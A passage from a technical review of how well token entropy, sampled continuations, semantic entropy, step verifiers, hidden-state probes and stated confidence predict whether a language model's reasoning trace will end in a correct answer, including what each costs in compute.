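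They also tested LogTokU on questions without added passages. Its AUROC for detecting unreliable answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 across three models and three datasets, and it beat the average log probability of the tokens in only three of the nine combinations. Its advantage over simpler scores in the original experiments therefore didn't hold reliably for other models and data.

This experiment used short answers to factual questions, not long traces. In a long trace, the model's earlier text is context for everything that follows. An uncorrected "3 × 12 = 34" supports 27 as the final answer in much the same way as a false passage would.

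### How reinforcement learning changes entropy

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more certain. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracks the entropy of a response's first token, which depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't vary between traces. This entropy fell steadily during training. It was much lower after training on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones, which suggests that rewarded responses drive the decline.

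Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO made it more certain of its incorrect responses as well as its correct ones. Entropy would have become a better warning of mistakes if certainty had grown only for correct responses. The average log probability of the tokens rose in both kinds of response, and the gap between the two narrowed. Penalising entropy during training made this effect stronger and rewarding entropy made it weaker, which supports a link between the loss of entropy and overconfidence.

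A narrower gap doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse, because the spread within each group may shrink too. Suppose that before training, right traces have an average entropy of 0.4 and wrong ones 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. After training, all these numbers are a tenth as large. If entropy is normally distributed within each group, AUROC is 0.76 both times. But a rule that flags traces with entropy above 0.5 would catch 69% of the wrong ones before training and essentially none afterwards. Anyone who uses such a threshold has to reset it after each round of training.

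In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) give the best evidence that some of the signal survives. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six versions of reinforcement learning. They then compared failed and successful traces of the same problems, which removes the effect of difficulty. Failed traces had higher average token entropy in all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. The other two were trained with GTPO, which had driven entropy close to zero.

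They trained each model only once. A higher average also doesn't show how well entropy would classify individual traces. The comparison required at least eight successes and eight failures on each problem, which left 40 to 57 problems per model. This excludes problems the model nearly always gets wrong, where one would expect the most consistent confident mistakes.

The loss of entropy is also uneven across tokens. Wang and colleagues, whose method trains on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens, found that more than 86% of the base model's top fifth stayed in the top fifth after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training mostly changed the entropy of tokens whose entropy was already high. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, describes average entropy falling while tokens with extremely high entropy became more common, though still rare. A warning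 based on the single most uncertain token could therefore go off more often even as the model became more certain overall.

A fall in token entropy doesn't show whether answer entropy rises or falls. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, measures the two separately.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured answer entropy from 256 responses to each question, before and after training, for two small Qwen2.5 models. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never answered correctly. On harder questions, the trained model often concentrated on wrong answers and became less likely to produce even an occasional right one. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 5% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over many wrong answers. If training moves nearly all the probability to one of those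 wrong answers, both the answer tokens and repeated sampling will indicate high confidence in a mistake.

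## What predicts continued correctness better, and at what cost?

A model's next-token probabilities often don't show that it has settled on a wrong answer. Other signals, which come from running the model further ahead or from a predictor trained on traces with known outcomes, use information that those probabilities lack.

### Sampling continuations

The most direct signal comes from continuing a prefix several times and checking the answers, which is how researchers estimate viability. Sampling six continuations of 10,000 tokens at each of 20 positions in a 10,000-token trace generates 1.2 million tokens. Each token takes one forward pass, or run of the network, so the sampling takes about 120 times as many passes as writing the trace did. Continuations from later positions are usually shorter. If the positions are evenly spaced and every continuation ends where the original trace did,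 the total falls to 630,000 tokens, still 63 times the length of the trace. Measuring entropy at every token of the trace takes no extra passes, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

With that much compute, each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.20 and also requires the answer key. Anyone who has the key can check the finished trace instead. On a new problem, continuations show only which answers the model gives and how often, unless a program can check those answers.

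Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed it from ten answers per question, grouping answers that implied each other. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as different. The answers were about a sentence long, so the study didn't test long reasoning traces.

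Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it can't choose between two answers to the same question.

Attempts can also agree on a wrong answer. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten attempts at the baker problem give the same answer, whether that is 29 or 27. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and they say it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

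*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tests whether agreement between answers separates right from wrong traces of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't inflate the result. The method keeps the first three-quarters of a trace, regenerates the rest once, and checks whether the answer is the same. The table gives the AUROC for this separation across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The DeepConf version here uses the model's confidence near the end of the trace.

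| Score | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after regeneration | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.80 |
| DeepConf | 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.76 |
| Self-verification | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.61 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.66 |

Regeneration was the best predictor in 15 of the 20 combinations, and it requires about 2,500 extra tokens for a 10,000-token trace. The two scores based on token probabilities, DeepConf and Self-Certainty, were below 0.43 on all four benchmarks for one model, Ministral3-14B, so its more confident traces were more often wrong.

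Regeneration often reproduced wrong answers too. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the regenerated answer matched the original 95.5% of the time when the original was right and 61.7% of the time when it was wrong. If 20% of the traces for a hard problem were right and these rates applied, agreement would raise the probability that an answer is right from 20% to just 28%, so the answer would still probably be wrong.

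### Step verifiers

A step verifier, or process reward model, shifts most of the sampling computation from use to training. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) built its training data without human labels by sampling continuations from each step. Reinforcement learning with the resulting verifier raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the verifier to choose among sampled solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

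These labels measure viability, so they are suitable here even though they were a poor guide to the first wrong step. They take a lot of compute to produce. Labelling 1,000 traces at 20 positions, with six continuations of 10,000 tokens each, would take 1.2 billion tokens. After that, the verifier needs to read each new trace only once.

The gains from *Math-Shepherd* show that a verifier can rank solutions usefully, but not that its scores are accurate probabilities. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of two process reward models with the success rates of sampled continuations. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems, partly because viability depends on which model continues the trace and how, and a verifier doesn't receive that information.

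Overestimates don't matter for ranking if they preserve the order, but they do matter for deciding how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. With $C=0.99$, a prefix with a viability of 0.5 needs 7 attempts and one with a viability of 0.1 needs 44. If the verifier gives 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the developer stops after 7 attempts and has only a 52% chance of a right answer.

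Park and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier's output layer on sampled continuations to predict several quantiles of the success rate instead of one number. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten. They report that this reduced calibration error and let them use fewer attempts without losing accuracy. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a method from optimal transport for the same purpose.

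Other recent verifiers predict different things, even when they learn only from final outcomes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a verifier to predict whether a prefix contains a logical error. By that definition, a prefix containing "3 × 12 = 34" is wrong however the reasoning continues, although its viability in the baker example is 0.70. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lets the reasoning move from a good state to a bad one and back, so it can reach a correct outcome with no errors or by recovering from one. That fits real traces better, but the score is the probability that the reasoning is in a good state now, not the probability that it will reach a correct answer.

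A verifier used to abandon traces will sometimes discard good ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* points out that abandoning a prefix is safe only if the test never rejects one that could succeed, and that learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

### Uncertainty about the verifier's verdict

Uncertainty can also be measured in a verifier. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) asked a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model whether each step of a solution contained an error. They sampled ten written critiques of each step, each ending in a yes or no, and computed the entropy of the combined verdict. They call this measure CoT Entropy, after "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.

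It predicted whether the verifier's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.680. An entropy computed from the critiques' token probabilities scored 0.408, worse than chance. Semantic entropy shows the same pattern, in that grouping outputs by their conclusion works better than measuring uncertainty over their wording.

The verifier was weak, though. It judged 78.6% of steps correctly, while a rule that called every step correct would have been right 88.8% of the time, since only 129 of the 1,152 steps contained errors, although that rule would never find an error. The method also takes a lot of compute, about 77 critiques from a large model for an average solution of 7.7 steps. CoT Entropy predicts whether the verifier's verdict on a step is right, so it doesn't measure viability.

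### Probes on hidden states

At each token, a model's layers compute vectors called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these vectors. It adds almost no computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled traces.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning model often changes course. They used another language model to extract the intermediate answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of the piece. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, but 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions.

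This is easier than predicting viability, since the answer is already in the text when the probe is applied. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece, 69% halfway through and 65% a tenth of the way through. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been more accurate than the probe at both earlier points. The probe may still have ranked answers usefully at those points, but these accuracies are weak evidence that it can predict a mistake in advance.

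The probe worked well as a stopping rule. Ending each trace at the first intermediate answer the probe scored above 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full traces. Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At a similar token count, that rule reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe, so the probe's score helped identify when to stop.

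Probes transfer only partly to new tasks. Those trained on GSM8K and MATH worked nearly as well on each other's problems as on their own, but scored 0.56 and 0.63 on KnowLogic. Some of that drop comes from KnowLogic itself, since even a probe trained on it reached only 0.67 there. The KnowLogic probe scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the three mathematics sets, though its probabilities were badly calibrated.

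*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes that separate recovering states from failed ones transfer among 25 tasks. The probes did better than chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.67 and 0.62. Transfer between arithmetic and the other kinds of reasoning was weaker. Some of the signal is clearly shared between tasks, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a probe for a new kind of task without testing it there.

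### A direct comparison with entropy

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) compared a probe with token entropy on the same prefixes. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting whether the final answer would be correct. Entropy combined with prefix length reached at most 0.59, after eight tokens.

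That is a very large gap, but problem difficulty probably accounts for much of it. Four tokens into a trace, the hidden states mostly reflect the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score that only separated the easy problems from the hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, though difficulty still varies within each group.

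David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so the probe may have learned partly to predict which problems the model could finish in time. David used only one trace per problem, so the experiment can't show whether the probe would tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. When Bulut rebuilt a similar early predictor and tested it on that comparison, it performed at chance.

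### Do probes find the point where a trace is lost?

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with the outcomes of sampled continuations. They used two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, and generally sampled 8 continuations at every second step. Since viability can dip and recover, they tracked the highest value at the current step or later:

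$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

A wrong trace counts as lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Some traces are lost from the start because the problem is too hard for the model, and others are lost partway through. The rest are near misses, which could still have been rescued at the last point tested.

A probe of the hidden states, trained on final outcomes, predicted whether a trace was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so reading the hidden states added only 0.03 or 0.04.

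The probe was least useful for deciding which traces to abandon. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the traces lost partway as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the near misses. This fits the idea that a model becomes more certain after settling on a wrong answer. A differently designed probe, trained partly on the success rates of continuations, gave near misses the higher scores. The hidden states therefore contain some of the relevant information, but training a probe on final outcomes doesn't necessarily extract it.

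Estimating viability itself was harder. A probe trained on the success rates had a larger average error than predicting zero at every step. Zero is a strong guess because many prefixes of wrong traces had no successful continuations, but a useful estimate of viability should beat it.

A rule based only on a trace's length located the step where the trace was lost at least as well as any single probe did. Two of the probes also had versions that took five next-token statistics as input, and those did worse than the length rule. This may be partly because the labels came from as few as four continuations per position.

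*What Am I Missing?* (2026) also checks a probe against sampled continuations, and reports Brier scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right, since a constant guess of about 80% would score 0.157 on a model that is right about 80% of the time.

### Stated confidence after longer reasoning

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, did this with DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to make it continue.

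When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to about 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with the longest traces. On factual questions, longer reasoning improved the confidence scores without making the answers more accurate.

They compared this with semantic entropy from ten short answers, which used about 220 tokens in total.

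| Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

Podolak and Verma conclude that exploring alternatives matters more than the choice of uncertainty score. Reasoning brings up several possible answers, and the stated confidence summarises them. In support of this, a separate model that read only the trace produced very similar confidence values.

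The comparison at equal token counts only partly supports them, because semantic entropy still had a much higher AUROC. The two methods were also applied to different answers, since the model used reasoning in only one case.

A model may fail to put into words something that a probe can read from its hidden states, and the probe results suggest that those states contain some information about correctness. Their further claim that the model has no hidden sense of its own confidence to report therefore doesn't follow.

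The questions also ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME, so difficulty could explain much of the 0.88. In the within-problem comparison above, stated confidence averaged only 0.53, even though those models had reasoned at length.

### Can uncertainty guide a search?

*Can Uncertainty Metrics Guide Search?* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) tested six uncertainty scores as guides to choosing and revising answers. The experiment used complete answers, so it is only indirect evidence about searching over partial solutions.

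Choosing the least uncertain answer was usually more accurate than choosing at random but less accurate than majority voting. On MATH, choosing by semantic entropy gave the right answer 46.0% of the time, compared with 19.7% and 16.2% for two entropies based on the probabilities of whole responses. Uncertainty was more helpful for deciding which answers to revise. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy on MATH, while revising only the most uncertain ones raised it slightly, probably because fewer right answers were changed.

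Hu and colleagues tested ways to choose which partial solutions to continue. Continuing those with low average entropy produced right answers more often than continuing random ones. Smoothing each partial solution's entropy with the values from others of similar meaning helped further, and closed much of the gap to an ideal choice.

Neither the 21 scores in that experiment nor Liu and colleagues' test with forced continuations included a trained verifier or probe. None of these studies compares token entropy with a verifier or probe at predicting viability from the same prefixes. David's comparison comes closest, but it is about predicting the outcome of a single trace. Trained predictors therefore probably do better than entropy at a single token, but nobody yet knows by how much.

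### What each signal costs

The table shows how much computation it takes to apply each signal to one 10,000-token trace. Tokens read are those a network processes again without generating anything, which is much faster than generating tokens because the network can process many at once.

| Signal | Labels needed | Tokens generated | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy at every token | none | 0 | 0 |
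| Five dropout passes at every token | none | 0 | up to 50,000 |
| Hidden-state probe | outcomes, for training | 0 | 0 |
| Step verifier | step labels, for training | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stated confidence | none | a few | a few |
| Regenerating the last quarter | none | 2,500 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy, ten new traces | none | 100,000 | the answers, for grouping |
| Six continuations at 20 positions | answer key | 1,200,000 | 0 |

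A probe takes hardly more compute to run than entropy, so it is the natural alternative for monitoring every trace. The main burden is collecting labels to train it. Final outcomes are easy to collect, but the probe trained on them missed most of the traces that went wrong partway. Success rates from continuations are closer to what a developer wants to know, but they take far more compute to collect.

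Sampling takes less compute with fewer positions. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that first checks widely spaced steps and then narrows down the interval where the trace was lost. It needed an average of 6.6 positions per trace, a third of the 20 in the table, and came within two steps of the right place 80.4% of the time. The search still needs the answer key, and the 80.4% figure overstates its accuracy because the same continuations were also used to define the right place.
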